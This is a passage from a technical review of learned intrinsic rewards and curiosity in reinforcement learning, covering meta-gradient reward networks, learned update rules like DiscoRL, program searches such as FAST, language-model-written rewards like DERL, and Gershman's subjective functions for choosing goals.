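In the Hopper environment, restoring the missing terms made the gradient more complete but less useful. The single term that Zhang and colleagues use in their method did better than that term combined with two others, including the one in LIRPG. They suggest that the combined signal was noisy and pulled in conflicting directions. They also concede that their method needs task rewards to train the intrinsic reward, so extending it to sparse tasks looks particularly hard.

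### A reward learned over many lifetimes

An agent can get around this difficulty if its reward function was already learned from other agents. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, which introduced Empty Rooms, uses this set-up. LIRPG, by contrast, learns one task in one lifetime, and its reward depends only on the current state and action. That reward cannot give a bonus for a room the robot has not yet entered, because its input does not record where the robot has been.

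The later method replaces this reward function with a *recurrent* neural network, whose internal memory persists from one episode to the next. The network takes as input the agent's whole history, including actions, task rewards and the ends of episodes. The policy trains on the network's output alone. Only the reward network's parameters carry over from one lifetime to the next.

The outer objective is the *lifetime return*, the discounted extrinsic reward added up over all the episodes of a lifetime, averaged over random initial policies and tasks. This is the optimal reward problem with a neural network in place of a table of numbers. The meta-gradient is the average of

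L × ∂ log π(a|s)/∂θ × ∂θ/∂η

where L is the task reward from that moment to the end of the lifetime. The last two factors trace how the reward function, through the updates so far, made the action more or less probable. If the action led to a good remaining lifetime, the reward function changes so as to make such actions more probable in later agents.

Computing this exactly would mean going back through every policy update in the lifetime. In Empty Rooms the policy updates every eight steps, and a lifetime of 200 episodes with up to 100 steps each can contain 2,500 updates. Zheng and colleagues therefore cut the calculation off after five. To make up for some of what this loses, they train another recurrent network, the *lifetime value function*, to estimate how much task reward the rest of the lifetime will bring. If r₁ to rₙ are the next n task rewards and V is the network's estimate after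 them, then

L ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV

An agent that finds out in the third episode that a room is empty earns no reward at the time, but the discovery can raise V, and the reward function can learn from that rise immediately. The researchers ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times.

### What the learned rewards encouraged

In Empty Rooms, new robots trained with the finished reward network learned faster than robots trained on the task reward or with a visit-count bonus. Before the robot found the goal, the network rewarded it for going to places it had not visited. Afterwards, the network rewarded it for going straight back to the goal and stopped rewarding exploration. The count-based bonus and a prediction-error bonus kept rewarding exploration after there was nothing left to find. Nobody had written a novelty term into the network, so this is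 a clear case of something like curiosity emerging from an outer objective based only on points.

The comparison with those bonuses is less impressive than it looks, because the reward network had been trained over many lifetimes in the same building and had learned that there is exactly one goal. The robots using the bonuses started with no knowledge from earlier lifetimes, and a count-based bonus does not include the number of goals.

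In Random ABC, the agent moves around a 5-by-5 room containing three objects, and an episode ends when it reaches one of them. The objects get new values at the start of each lifetime and keep them throughout it. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. A sensible agent never touches B, tries A and C once each, and then sticks with the better one. The learned reward produced nearly this behaviour. In one lifetime, where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the reward favoured A in the first episode, whichever of A and C the agent had not tried in the second, and A in the third. Going to B earned negative intrinsic reward in all three.

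The reward network acts as a memory here. The policy retains what it found in earlier episodes only through slow changes in its parameters. The reward network keeps a record of those episodes, and its output changes as soon as the agent discovers what an object is worth. It therefore does some of the learning within a lifetime, as well as supplying a standard for the policy to learn from.

Key-Box adds a key, which has no reward of its own, that the agent must collect before it can open any of three boxes. The agent, the key and the boxes start each episode in random places, which gives more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration. The learned reward helped for the same reason as in Boxes, where a reward for opening the box came before the reward for eating.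 In Key-Box, however, learning by gradient found the useful intermediate step in a space far too large to search by trial.

In Non-stationary ABC, one of A and C is worth 1 and the other −1, and these values swap every 250 episodes in a lifetime of 1,000. Agents with the learned reward recovered quickly after each swap. The reward network started to penalise the object the agent currently preferred a few episodes before the swap, which made the policy more random and so easier to redirect. The network could learn this timing because the swaps came on the same schedule in every lifetime.

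Zheng and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. A reward network that received only the current step, without the history, did much worse. Replacing the lifetime return with the return from a single episode hurt performance in Random ABC, Non-stationary ABC and Key-Box. Trying object A for the first time may end the episode with a reward of −1, which counts as a mistake unless the outer loop optimizes return over the whole lifetime.

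### "What to do" and "how to do it"

An outer loop can pass on a policy, or a starting point for one, instead of a reward function. Zheng and colleagues describe a reward function as knowledge of what to do and a policy as knowledge of how to do it. For example, a reward function might make an unexplored corner worth reaching, while a policy might include a habit of pressing "left" at the doorway.

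Two methods that pass on a policy served as comparisons for the learned reward. MAML learns an initial policy that adapts to a new task after a few updates. RL² learns a recurrent policy that runs through the whole lifetime and adapts through its memory. Both did well from the first episodes because their policies could already navigate the grid, while an agent with the learned reward had to begin with random moves. RL² did better overall than the learned reward, but agents with the learned reward eventually reached about the same level as RL², and they outperformed MAML.

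The methods ranked differently when the researchers altered the agent. In one test, they reversed the controls, so "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. New agents learned well from the same reward network, while MAML and RL² did badly because their policies were tied to the old controls. In another test, the agent gained four diagonal moves, and the reward network was again useful. The MAML and RL² policies could not be used without changes because they have no outputs for the new moves. The reward network works in both cases because it scores the changes that actions cause, not the actions themselves. LIRPG's reward function does score actions, so reversing the controls would presumably attach its rewards to the wrong moves.

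Zheng and colleagues trained the reward network with actor-critic agents and found that the learned reward was also useful to agents that used Q-learning. This is compatible with the finding of Booth and colleagues that reward functions which suit one learner may do badly with another, since a reward can be useful to a second kind of learner without being the best one for it.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an outer loop can produce something that counts as a criterion. The learned reward ranks outcomes, is separable from any particular way of reaching them, and can guide an agent whose controls have changed. It is harder to say whether this portability counts for or against the reward being the agent's own. The network looks exogenous by Gershman's test because it works unchanged for agents with different moves and learning methods, but its output depends on each agent's history,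 as a visit-count bonus does. Two people can also both care about honesty without it being any less each person's own value.

### The cost of differentiating through learning

Five updates out of 2,500 cover only 40 steps in Empty Rooms, less than half of a full-length episode. The lifetime value function helps account for later consequences, but it does not restore the missing part of the gradient, which is the effect of an early reward on the policy hundreds of updates later. Although the outer objective is called "lifetime return", it also discounts task reward by 1% per step, so a point earned 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of its value.

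Researchers accept short horizons because longer ones need more computing resources. A policy update already uses a gradient, so a meta-gradient requires the gradient of a gradient. The standard procedure keeps the intermediate results of each inner update in memory until it has worked back through them, and memory use and computing time grow in proportion to the number of updates. According to *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025), this often restricts researchers to small models and short horizons, and it is still unclear whether the approach can work for networks with billions of parameters.

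Kemaev and colleagues' own method computes the exact gradient with less memory and time. Software can compute derivatives backwards from the result or forwards from the inputs. Common libraries go backwards twice, once for the inner gradient and once for the outer one, and store many intermediate results. The new method runs one of the two passes forwards, so it doesn't need to store the results of the inner backward pass. In a representative case, this cut working memory by up to 95% and running time by about 25%. The calculation still has to pass through every inner update, so the horizon can be longer but not unlimited.

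For language models, researchers often avoid the full two-level calculation. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2025)* describes it as requiring a lot of computation at that size, so its method alternates between improving the reward model for a while and training the language model on the current reward. This still produces a learned reward, but no gradient passes through the language model's own learning.

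### From learned rewards to learned learning rules

The largest successes of meta-gradients since the LIRPG and grid-world experiments have come from learning something other than the reward. In 2020 *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* presented a method that learns a whole update rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should use the predictions. A 2025 *Nature* paper by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues took this much further with a system called DiscoRL. Satinder Singh, who helped to formulate the optimal reward problem, co-wrote that paper and both papers by Zheng and colleagues.

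DiscoRL trains a large population of agents, each in its own environment. They share one neural network, the meta-network, which takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent then updates its parameters to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so their use can be learned in the outer loop. The outer loop backpropagates through the agents' updates to compute the meta-gradient, which it uses to adjust the meta-network so that the agents earn more reward.

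Oh and colleagues trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, on those games plus two more collections of environments. The resulting rules matched or outperformed leading human-designed algorithms on several benchmarks. They also worked in environments not used in training that had very different observations and actions, including the dungeon game *NetHack*. Performance rose with the number and variety of training environments. The free predictions carried information about coming events, such as large rewards.

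This removes some of the doubt about whether meta-gradients can work outside grid worlds. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), producing Disco103 took 2,048 specialised processor cores running for 60 hours, with agent lifetimes of 20 million to 200 million steps. Gaspard, an independent researcher, reran the procedure on a much smaller scale, using 16 games generated by random neural networks. The trained rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 evaluation games, including 10 that were not used in training. But it did worse than DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, on most of them. With only one small training run, it is impossible to tell whether the random games, the limited computing or both held the rule back.

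DiscoRL learns a rule for updating the agent rather than a reward. The points in each game stay as they were, and the meta-network determines how the agent changes in response to them. DiscoRL therefore doesn't fit either side of the contrast between what to do and how to do it very well. Like the learned reward of Zheng and colleagues, its rule carries over to agents with different actions, but it gives them a way of learning. A DiscoRL agent may still have tendencies that nobody designed, such as a habit of trying unfamiliar actions. If so, they are mixed into the update rule, and a researcher could not take out a separate function to examine as the agent's criterion.

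The learned rule also shows little sign of making intrinsic rewards unnecessary. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested Disco103 on DeepSea, a standard exploration problem in which the agent finds the reward only after an unbroken run of correct moves. When the run was 12 moves long, Disco103 solved the problem in 12 of 15 attempts, and A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. None of them was reliable on longer runs. Luo found that the rule's internal memory, which lasts through the agent's lifetime, instead helped agents learn from small rewards. In a simple ball-catching game, agents learned well whether Luo multiplied the rewards by a thousandth or by a thousand, but they no longer coped with the smaller rewards when the memory was reset after every update. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation (2026)* raises the question of how such a rule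 behaves when the agent has a teammate that is also learning, since the rule was trained on single agents in stable environments.

Work on learned rewards themselves continues on a smaller scale. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reviews several successors to LIRPG. One learns how much weight to give a bonus that a person suggests, so that it can use good advice and ignore bad advice. In another, a second agent sets the rewards and learns by reinforcement to improve the first agent's score. The review names the amount of computation they need as the main limitation of these methods. It also finds that none of the reviewed methods that choose a bonus by its measured effect on the task score can guarantee that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. This need not be a fault for a limited agent, since the rewards that helped most in the worm world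 had to change which policy looked best. But a designer who uses such a method depends on the outer loop to detect when the agent has learned to prefer the bonus to the task.

Theorists are also studying how much data these two-level problems require. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity (2026)* studies a version in which the outer objective depends on the best policy for the current reward, as though the agent had finished learning. This makes the mathematics easier but leaves out the agent's progress during learning, which is when the learned rewards in Empty Rooms and Random ABC had their effect.

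The outer loop can also search over programs instead of using meta-gradients. This needs no derivatives and produces rules that people can read. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a severe lack of comparisons between the different approaches, so the popularity of gradients is not in itself good evidence that they work best.

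## Searching for curiosity rules written as programs

A search over programs needs a set of building blocks and a way to test each combination. *Genetic programming*, one of the older methods, starts with a population of random programs, keeps those that do best, and makes new ones by altering and recombining them. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used it to find reward functions for the world where an agent must drink to be able to eat. With the agent's hunger and thirst as inputs, it found a better function than the exhaustive search of Singh and colleagues, because it could use any number, not just those on a coarse list. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the function slightly, and adding up to four inputs of random numbers slowed the search relatively little.

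Niekum's reward functions were for one small environment. Alet and colleagues wanted a curiosity rule that would work in very different environments, including ones where the agent has different sensory inputs and actions.

### Building blocks for a curiosity module

The curiosity module consists of two programs. One computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's latest step (its state, its action and the state it reached). The other, the *reward combiner*, merges this intrinsic reward with the task reward and passes the result to the policy learner, which is PPO with all its settings fixed.

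Each program is a small graph in which operations feed their outputs to other operations. Some operations do arithmetic, such as adding two numbers or measuring the distance between two lists of numbers. Others store recent inputs, look up the most similar stored input, or run neural networks. The networks start each lifetime with random weights, and some train while the agent acts. This training gives the program a memory, because a network usually predicts better in the kinds of situation it has trained on. Random network distillation is easy to write in this language because it needs only two networks, a distance and a training step.

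The data types let the same program run in a maze or on a simulated robot without anyone rewriting it. There are four types: a real number, a state, an action, and a "feature", which is always a list of 32 numbers. States and actions have no fixed form until the program runs. A network that turns states into features becomes an image-processing network if the agent sees pictures, and a simpler one if it receives a list of joint angles.

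The language also does not cover visit-count bonuses or learning progress, so the search could not have rediscovered two of the best-known hand-written rules. It has no way to generate goals either, so any rule the search finds will score experiences rather than choose goals.

### Testing 26,000 programs

To keep the search manageable, Alet and colleagues allowed at most seven operations per program. They then discarded bad candidates without training any agents. To find duplicates, they fed pairs of programs the same made-up data for tens of steps and compared the outputs. They also removed programs whose networks could meet their training objective without using their inputs. For example, a network trained to output zero can do so while ignoring the state. About 52,000 programs remained.

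They tested 26,000 of these programs, in an order based on predicting each program's score from its structure. The predictor counts how often each operation appears in a program and bases its prediction on the ten most similar programs with known scores. Its predictions correlated only moderately with the actual scores (0.54, where 1 would be perfect), but they were still useful. From earlier results, they estimated that testing half of the programs in this order would find 88% of the best 1%, compared with 50% in an arbitrary order. They made one choice in ten at random so that the search did not neglect unusual programs. They also stopped a test early if the agent's learning curve fell well below those of the leading programs. The whole search took ten hours on 32 GPUs, or about 13 GPU-days.

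This first search scored each program by the number of distinct cells its agents visited in an image-based grid world over a lifetime of 2,500 steps. It did not measure task reward, although the overall aim was a module that increases task reward over a lifetime. About 0.5% of the programs did significantly better than the rest.

Alet and colleagues had already decided that exploring was good and were looking for a rule that produces it, so their search could not test their idea that curiosity evolved because it is useful later. The reward network from Empty Rooms is better evidence for that idea, because its outer objective counted only points.

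### How FAST works

The highest-scoring program, which Alet and colleagues call FAST (Fast Action-Space Transition), has only five operations. Thirteen of the 16 best programs are variants of it.

FAST contains a single neural network, which takes in a state and scores each possible action. Suppose the robot moves forward from a corridor into a junction. The program runs the network on both the corridor square and the junction, and the intrinsic reward is the distance between the two outputs. It also trains the network to predict, from the junction, the action the robot just took ("forward").

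If the scores are converted to probabilities for simplicity, the output might be 80% forward, 10% left and 10% right in the corridor, and 20%, 70% and 10% at the junction. The differences are 0.6, 0.6 and 0, so the distance is √(0.36 + 0.36), or about 0.85. For two neighboring corridor squares, the outputs might be 80%, 10%, 10% and 75%, 15%, 10%, which gives a distance of only about 0.07.

The network trains on the robot's own actions, so it gradually learns to imitate the robot's policy. FAST therefore rewards the robot, roughly, for moving between places where it tends to behave differently. A robot that turns left and right at random everywhere will earn almost nothing, even though it switches actions often, because the network will give much the same output in every state.

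The formula has no term for novelty, so novelty can affect the reward only through the network's outputs in states it has rarely trained on. The reward still depends on the robot's habits, so FAST looks endogenous by Gershman's test, like a visit-count bonus.

The other three programs in the top 16 are variants of a more complicated one that uses three networks. One is fixed and random, as in random network distillation, and the other two are trained. The first trained network makes a kind of prediction forwards in time and the second reverses it, so that passing a state through both should give the random network's output for that state. The program passes both the old and the new state through the two trained networks, and the reward is the distance between the results. The reward tends to be large when the predictions are poor, which is usual in unfamiliar places, and when the agent has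 moved to a very different state. Alet and colleagues named the program *cycle-consistency intrinsic motivation*, after a technique for translating images from one style to another and back.

### From curiosity to the task on a fixed schedule

The task reward came in when Alet and colleagues searched for the reward combiner. They did this in *Lunar Lander*, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, with an early program that resembled random network distillation. Out of 2,500 candidates with five or fewer operations, the best was

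r̂ = [(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] / (1 + i)

where i is the intrinsic reward, r is the task reward, and r̂ is the reward that the policy learner receives. T is the length of the lifetime and t is the current step, so t/T runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the intrinsic reward is 0.1 throughout, and reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1. At the start of the agent's life, r̂ on reaching the goal is 1.1 × 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.10. Halfway through, it is (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5) / 1.1 = 0.51, and at the end it is (0.1 × 0.1 + 1) / 1.1 = 0.92.

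| Point in the lifetime | Reward on an ordinary step | Reward on reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Halfway | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| End | 0.01 | 0.92 |

Reaching the goal has no effect at first on the reward the policy learner receives, but by the end it determines almost all of that reward. This shift depends on how much time has passed, not on what the agent has found out. A robot that finds the goal in its third episode still earns rewards mainly for curiosity, and a robot that never finds it loses its curiosity reward at the same rate. The learned reward in Empty Rooms was more sensible, because it stopped rewarding exploration once the robot had found the goal. The combiner must also be given the length of the agent's lifetime in advance.

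The handover works only if the intrinsic reward stays small. If i is 1 at the end of life, the formula gives (1 + r)/2, and half of the reward for reaching the goal still comes from curiosity.

An outer loop can also search for a schedule that changes the weights of different bonuses during training. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined three hand-written bonuses: one for having any visible effect, one for visiting unfamiliar states, and one for being close to the goal. The search set the weight of each at five points during training, while the task reward stayed at full strength. The expected order, based on child development, was effects first, then novelty, then the goal. In both tasks tested, novelty dominated the early part of training instead.

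That fits the idea that curiosity should come first, but the schedules were not very reliable. On the easier task, finding a key and unlocking a door, all four search methods beat the task reward alone, and the best scored 0.744 against 0.668. On the harder task, only one method did, by 0.902 to 0.871. Two of the others produced schedules that scored zero in seven of ten training runs. The search scored each schedule on a single training run, so it could easily have picked one that did well by luck.

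### How well the discovered programs travel

Alet and colleagues took the 2,000 best programs from the grid world and tested them in *Lunar Lander* and *Acrobot*, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum. Exploration in the grid predicted task reward well in both. More than 90% of the programs that had scored above 400 in the grid also did well in the new environments, even though lifetimes there were at least 15 times as long and the agent received lists of numbers instead of images.

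They then tested the best 16 programs on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper. They compared the programs with three published curiosity rules and with four weak baselines whose intrinsic reward was either constant or random noise. The table gives their intervals for the mean reward per episode, which extend one standard deviation either way.

| Source of intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
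|---|---|---|
| Constants and noise | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Best 16 programs from the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Three published rules | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The discovered programs clearly beat the weak baselines but only matched the published rules, whose interval has a higher midpoint for both robots. It is still impressive that rules selected in a small grid world were this useful to robots with continuous movements. But each interval pools all the algorithms in its group, with only two training runs per algorithm, so the table doesn't show how well FAST itself did.

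The baselines may also have been weaker than they look. All the agents used the combiner, and with an intrinsic reward of zero the formula reduces to (t/T) × r. So the agent with no curiosity received a scaled-down task reward for most of its lifetime, instead of the full reward an ordinary PPO agent would get.

A 2024 re-implementation in ICLR Blogposts did compare the two programs with ordinary PPO, random network distillation and another published rule. It trained each agent 30 times in two environments. In an empty grid world, both programs did well, and FAST agents took more varied routes to the goal than the others. However, the confidence intervals of all the methods overlapped. In deep sea, which requires an unbroken run of correct moves, both programs did worse than the published rules, and the cycle-consistency program did about as well as PPO.

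The intrinsic rewards also rose during training in both environments, rather than falling as the agents became familiar with their surroundings. This seems unsurprising for FAST, because an agent that has learned something will behave more differently in different places, which pushes the network's outputs further apart. The rise also means that the combiner might not shift control to the task as intended. A simplified version of the cycle-consistency program used its networks' prediction error as the reward. That reward did fall with familiarity, and the simplified program did better in deep sea.

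The re-implementation suggests that FAST may also do badly where the best policy behaves in much the same way in every state. Deep sea is an extreme case, because the best policy there is to go right at every step, and FAST would give almost no reward for that. These results are not conclusive, because the re-implementation added the intrinsic reward to the task reward with a fixed weight, left out the combiner, and may contain a bug. But they suggest that a search which only measures cells visited in a grid can select a rule that is good at covering grids.

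### Reward rules written by language models

Most of the programs in Alet and colleagues' search were useless, as one would expect from combining operations blindly. A language model can propose code that is more likely to make sense. The best-known early example is Eureka, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions and revised them based on the performance of agents trained with them. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka's rewards were as good as those of human experts in 83% of 29 environments, including one where a robot hand spins a pen. Each round of proposals required full training runs, with thousands of policy updates.

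GPT-4 did not change during this process, because it received the results only through its prompt. In *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) instead train the model that writes the rewards. Their system, DERL, uses a small language model of half a billion parameters as its *proposer*, which writes arithmetic expressions that combine four signals supplied by the researchers. For an agent doing household tasks, one signal records whether the agent completed the task. The other three measure how well its actions matched its stated intentions, such as exploring or planning, in the first, middle and last thirds of the attempt.

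At each outer step, the proposer writes eight expressions. Each is used as the reward to train a separate language model, the policy, on part of the training data. DERL then measures how often each policy succeeds on the remaining data. This validation score is the proposer's reward, so the proposer becomes more likely to write expressions like those that led to good policies.

No gradient passes through the policy's learning in DERL, despite the word "differentiable" in the paper's title. The inner training run is a black box that returns a score, and the only gradient is the ordinary one that changes the probability of the proposer's output. DERL is therefore closer to a program search that learns which candidates to propose than to the meta-gradient methods of Zheng and colleagues.

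Cheng and colleagues tested DERL on household tasks in a text-based world called ALFWorld, on school-level experiments in ScienceWorld, and on mathematics problems. In the hardest version of the first two, the agent faced types of task that it had not trained on. These are the success rates:

| Reward for the policy | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, new task types | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
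| Success only | 29.7% | 10.9% | 58.8% |
| Average of the four signals | 30.5% | 18.0% | 55.8% |
| DERL | 65.0% | 30.1% | 60.2% |

The gains are large in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where an attempt takes many steps and a single success signal at the end gives little guidance, but small in mathematics, where a correct answer is already a good signal. Averaging the signals made the policy worse at MATH problems, so the choice of expression matters.

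A further comparison used school mathematics problems and a smaller policy. The policy reached 79.2% with DERL's reward, 77.2% when GPT-4o wrote the expressions and saw their scores in its prompt, and 76.5% with the best expression from an untrained proposer. The average quality of the proposals improved over seven steps only for the proposer being trained. The comparison suggests that training a proposer can make up for a large difference in size, though a newer model than GPT-4o might do better.

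Some of the search's choices are probably due to noise. The proposer once wrote the same expression three times in one step, and the policies trained on it scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. Differences of that size are enough to change the ranking of many working expressions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are better for separating working rewards from broken ones than for ranking the working ones.

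DERL's rewards are not curiosity rules, since every signal concerns how well the agent does a known task. The same is true of most recent work with language models. *RF-Agent* (2026) instructs its model that the new reward function "should have a higher task score", and *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robot navigation in a similar way. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies tasks with rare rewards, which are the usual reason for adding curiosity. Its language model works from a description of the environment and revises the reward after short test runs. The paper compares this approach with random network distillation because the latter needs no knowledge of the task.

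### Rewards that evolve without a task

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, come closer to searching for an agent's own interests, because their search uses no task reward. Language models write a population of reward programs, and each program trains its own policy. Every policy is then scored under every reward.

A reward survives if the policy trained on it scores better on that reward than random behaviour does, and no other policy scores higher. For example, in an environment where agents move cards between a deck, a hand and a table, one reward might favour filling the table and another emptying the hand. If the table-filling policy turns out to be better at emptying the hand than the policy trained to do so, the hand-emptying reward is eliminated. The surviving rewards are therefore ones that an agent can learn from in the time available and that lead to behaviour the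 rest of the population does not already provide.

One language model, the Planner, uses the scores and the population's diversity to pick parents from the survivors and describe what the next rewards should encourage. A second model turns these descriptions into code. Behaviour in the final populations was 1.8 times as diverse as without the Planner. To test whether the policies were useful afterwards, Bolouri and colleagues trained a controller to choose among 15 frozen policies on ten card tasks, which they had fixed before the search began. After 10,000 episodes, this controller usually beat a new policy that had trained on the task for 20,000. These counts exclude the computation used to evolve the policies, so the method saves computation overall only if the policies are reused on enough later tasks.

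Nobody told these agents what to do with the cards, but Bolouri and colleagues set the standards for the outer loop. They chose the survival rule and decided to give the Planner a measure of diversity. A reward program survives because it meets those standards, even if no person would have thought of it.

In both Habitats and DERL, the language model writes rewards for another learner, not for itself. Language models can also write the learning rule instead of the rewards. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) does this by adapting a method for evolving reward functions, which makes it a counterpart of DiscoRL that writes rules as programs.

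### What programs and networks can each express

A reward network with many adjustable numbers can store detailed facts about the worlds it trained in, such as the number of goals in Empty Rooms. A program with seven operations is too small to store such facts. It stores a procedure, such as "compare the predicted actions in two neighbouring states", and its networks must learn about the world from scratch in each lifetime.

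Programs written by language models fall in between. They can refer to objects in the environment, such as the cards on the table, so they can contain specific knowledge. But the programs in Habitats lose any stored information at the end of each episode, so unlike the learned reward in Random ABC, they can't depend on earlier episodes.

Alet and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches when the inputs stay the same from task to task. A search would determine the program's structure, and its networks would start with trained weights instead of random ones.

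### How far each transfers

The less a learned reward or curiosity rule stores about particular worlds, the easier it is to move to a new one. The learned reward networks of Zheng and colleagues carried over to altered agents, but each takes as input the observations from a particular kind of grid and could not process the joint angles of a walking robot. FAST can run in both settings, though its results in deep sea show that a rule can run in an environment without helping the agent there.

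Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested transfer unusually carefully, publicly recording the planned comparisons before the search began. The rewards in this search are simpler than Alet and colleagues' programs because they share one formula and differ only in 12 numbers. The agent has four needs that work somewhat like thirst: to see a new view, to pick something up, to put something down, and to open or close something. Each need starts at 0.5, may grow over time, and shrinks when the relevant event happens. The reward is the resulting drop in the weighted sum of the squared needs.

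The search used two tasks about keys, doors and boxes, and a third task, with several rooms, tested transfer. Agents using the selected reward solved the third task in only four of 20 training runs, but agents using the task reward alone, a novelty bonus, or the best reward from a random search of the same size never solved it. Agents using a reward that Metoyer had written by hand, with the right key and the right door marked as the events that count, solved it in all 20. On one of the two original tasks, the selected reward did much better than the hand-written reward, which had no such information there.

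### Whether anyone can read the criterion

The rewards from Metoyer's formula can be calculated by hand, whereas researchers have to infer what a reward network favours from the rewards it gives in many situations. The selected reward gives the need to pick something up a weight of 0.632. One pickup empties that need, so the first pickup of an episode earns 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16, apart from small effects of the other needs. The need never grows back, so later pickups earn nothing.

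Metoyer planned to give the agent a button that sets all its needs to zero. One can calculate from the weights alone that pressing it at the first step earns a reward of about 0.64, the most that an agent can earn in a whole episode. Metoyer therefore predicted that learning would collapse, and it did. Agents solved one of the original tasks in all 20 training runs without the button and in four with it. Agents with no intrinsic reward had solved it in eight.

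By the end of training, the agents were pressing the button less often than they would have at random, so they don't seem to have become fixated on it. The collapse may instead come from the formula. Once the agent presses the button, picking up the key and opening the door earn no intrinsic reward for the rest of the episode, so nothing guides the agent towards the goal. The search could not have protected against this, because the environments where it compared rewards had no button.

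Other programs are much harder to understand, even when one can see every operation. Alet and colleagues thank a colleague for suggesting what their cycle-consistency program computes, and write that it was hard to make sense of even in hindsight. The re-implementation in ICLR Blogposts also describes its intrinsic reward as confusing. FAST is simple enough to explain in a paragraph, but one can't tell from that explanation that the reward will keep rising as the agent learns, because this depends on the weights of its network, which change throughout the agent's life.

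Even a reward written as plain arithmetic can be misleading. One of DERL's expressions is g₁ + g₂ × g₃/2 − g₄/3, where g₁ is success and the others are the scores for the three parts of the attempt. The minus sign penalises good steps near the end. It is unclear from the formula why that should help, and it may not, since the validation scores are noisy. Other expressions give some signals weights of a ten-thousandth or less, but even these can affect what the policy learns. DERL's training method compares several attempts at the same problem and rescales the differences between their rewards, so if all the attempts succeed, a tiny term can decide which of them the policy learns from. To know what such a criterion favours in practice, one has to read the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

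In Alet and colleagues' set-up, the policy learner receives only the curiosity rule's output, so the agent has no access to the rule itself, even though it is written as a readable program.

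## From rewarding experiences to choosing goals

A curiosity rule such as FAST scores the robot's experiences but doesn't pick a destination. Colas and colleagues call such rewards knowledge-based, because they compare what the agent experiences with what it already knows or expects. On their account, an agent has a goal only if it represents a future outcome and its behaviour depends on that representation. In practice, such an agent uses a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes the current state and the current goal as input. At the same junction, the robot turns right if its goal is in the east room and left if its goal is in the west room. A robot with only a curiosity bonus has a single policy for the junction, which changes only as the robot learns.

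### When a reward does the work of a goal

A reward for experiences can sometimes work much like a criterion for choosing goals. In one lifetime of Random ABC, Zheng and colleagues' learned reward steered the agent to one promising object, then to the other, then back to the better of the two. A goal-setting agent with good judgement would have chosen the same sequence. The reward network could produce this sequence because it keeps a record of earlier episodes.

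But the policy learner received only a stream of numbers. It could not compare the objects in advance by the reward each would bring, or go to a particular object on request. The composite agent contained a ranking of outcomes, but no part of it used that ranking to decide what to attempt. This design works if few outcomes are worth pursuing and the policy can adjust quickly after each switch. With thousands of possible goals, many of them impossible, an agent needs a way to choose one before it acts.

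Learning progress can be used to reward experiences or to choose goals. It began as a reward for better predictions, and according to Colas and colleagues, researchers did not suggest applying it to competence at goals until 2007. Used this way, it can determine what a robot practises next.

### Goals as settings of a reward function

Gershman's *Subjective functions*, from December 2025, is about where the standard for choosing goals could come from. It treats a goal as a setting of the reward function. If g is the goal state, then

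R_g(s) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise

An agent that chooses g therefore chooses its own reward. This also holds for richer goals, such as a set of weights on features of the world.

This creates decision problems at two levels. At the lower level, the goal is fixed and the agent chooses actions. At the upper level, the agent chooses the goal, based on its current goal and its *agent state*, the internal features that matter to the choice, such as its estimates of what it can achieve. Pursuing a goal changes the agent state, which can change the best goal to choose next. A *subjective function* is the measure of long-term value that the agent maximises at the upper level.

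Mathematically, one could merge the two problems by counting the agent's internal features as part of the environment. Gershman keeps them apart partly because an agent has fewer possibilities to consider once it has settled on a goal. But the agent may then persist with a bad goal, as people often do.

Any function could fill this role, so Gershman proposes five criteria for a good one. It should lead the agent to cover a broad range of goals rather than cycling among a few. It should widen that range efficiently, by favouring achievable goals and moving on once the agent has achieved them. It should reuse calculations the agent already makes in ordinary learning. It should be hard to game by self-deception, such as treating every state as infinitely rewarding. It should not depend on awkward modelling choices, such as whether hunger is part of the state. Simply maximising value fails the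 first criterion, because the agent would keep choosing the nearest easy goal.

### Expected prediction error

Gershman's candidate starts from the *prediction error*, a quantity that many reinforcement-learning agents already compute. If V̂(s) is the agent's estimate of how much reward will follow from state s, the error on moving to s′ is

δ = R_g(s) + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

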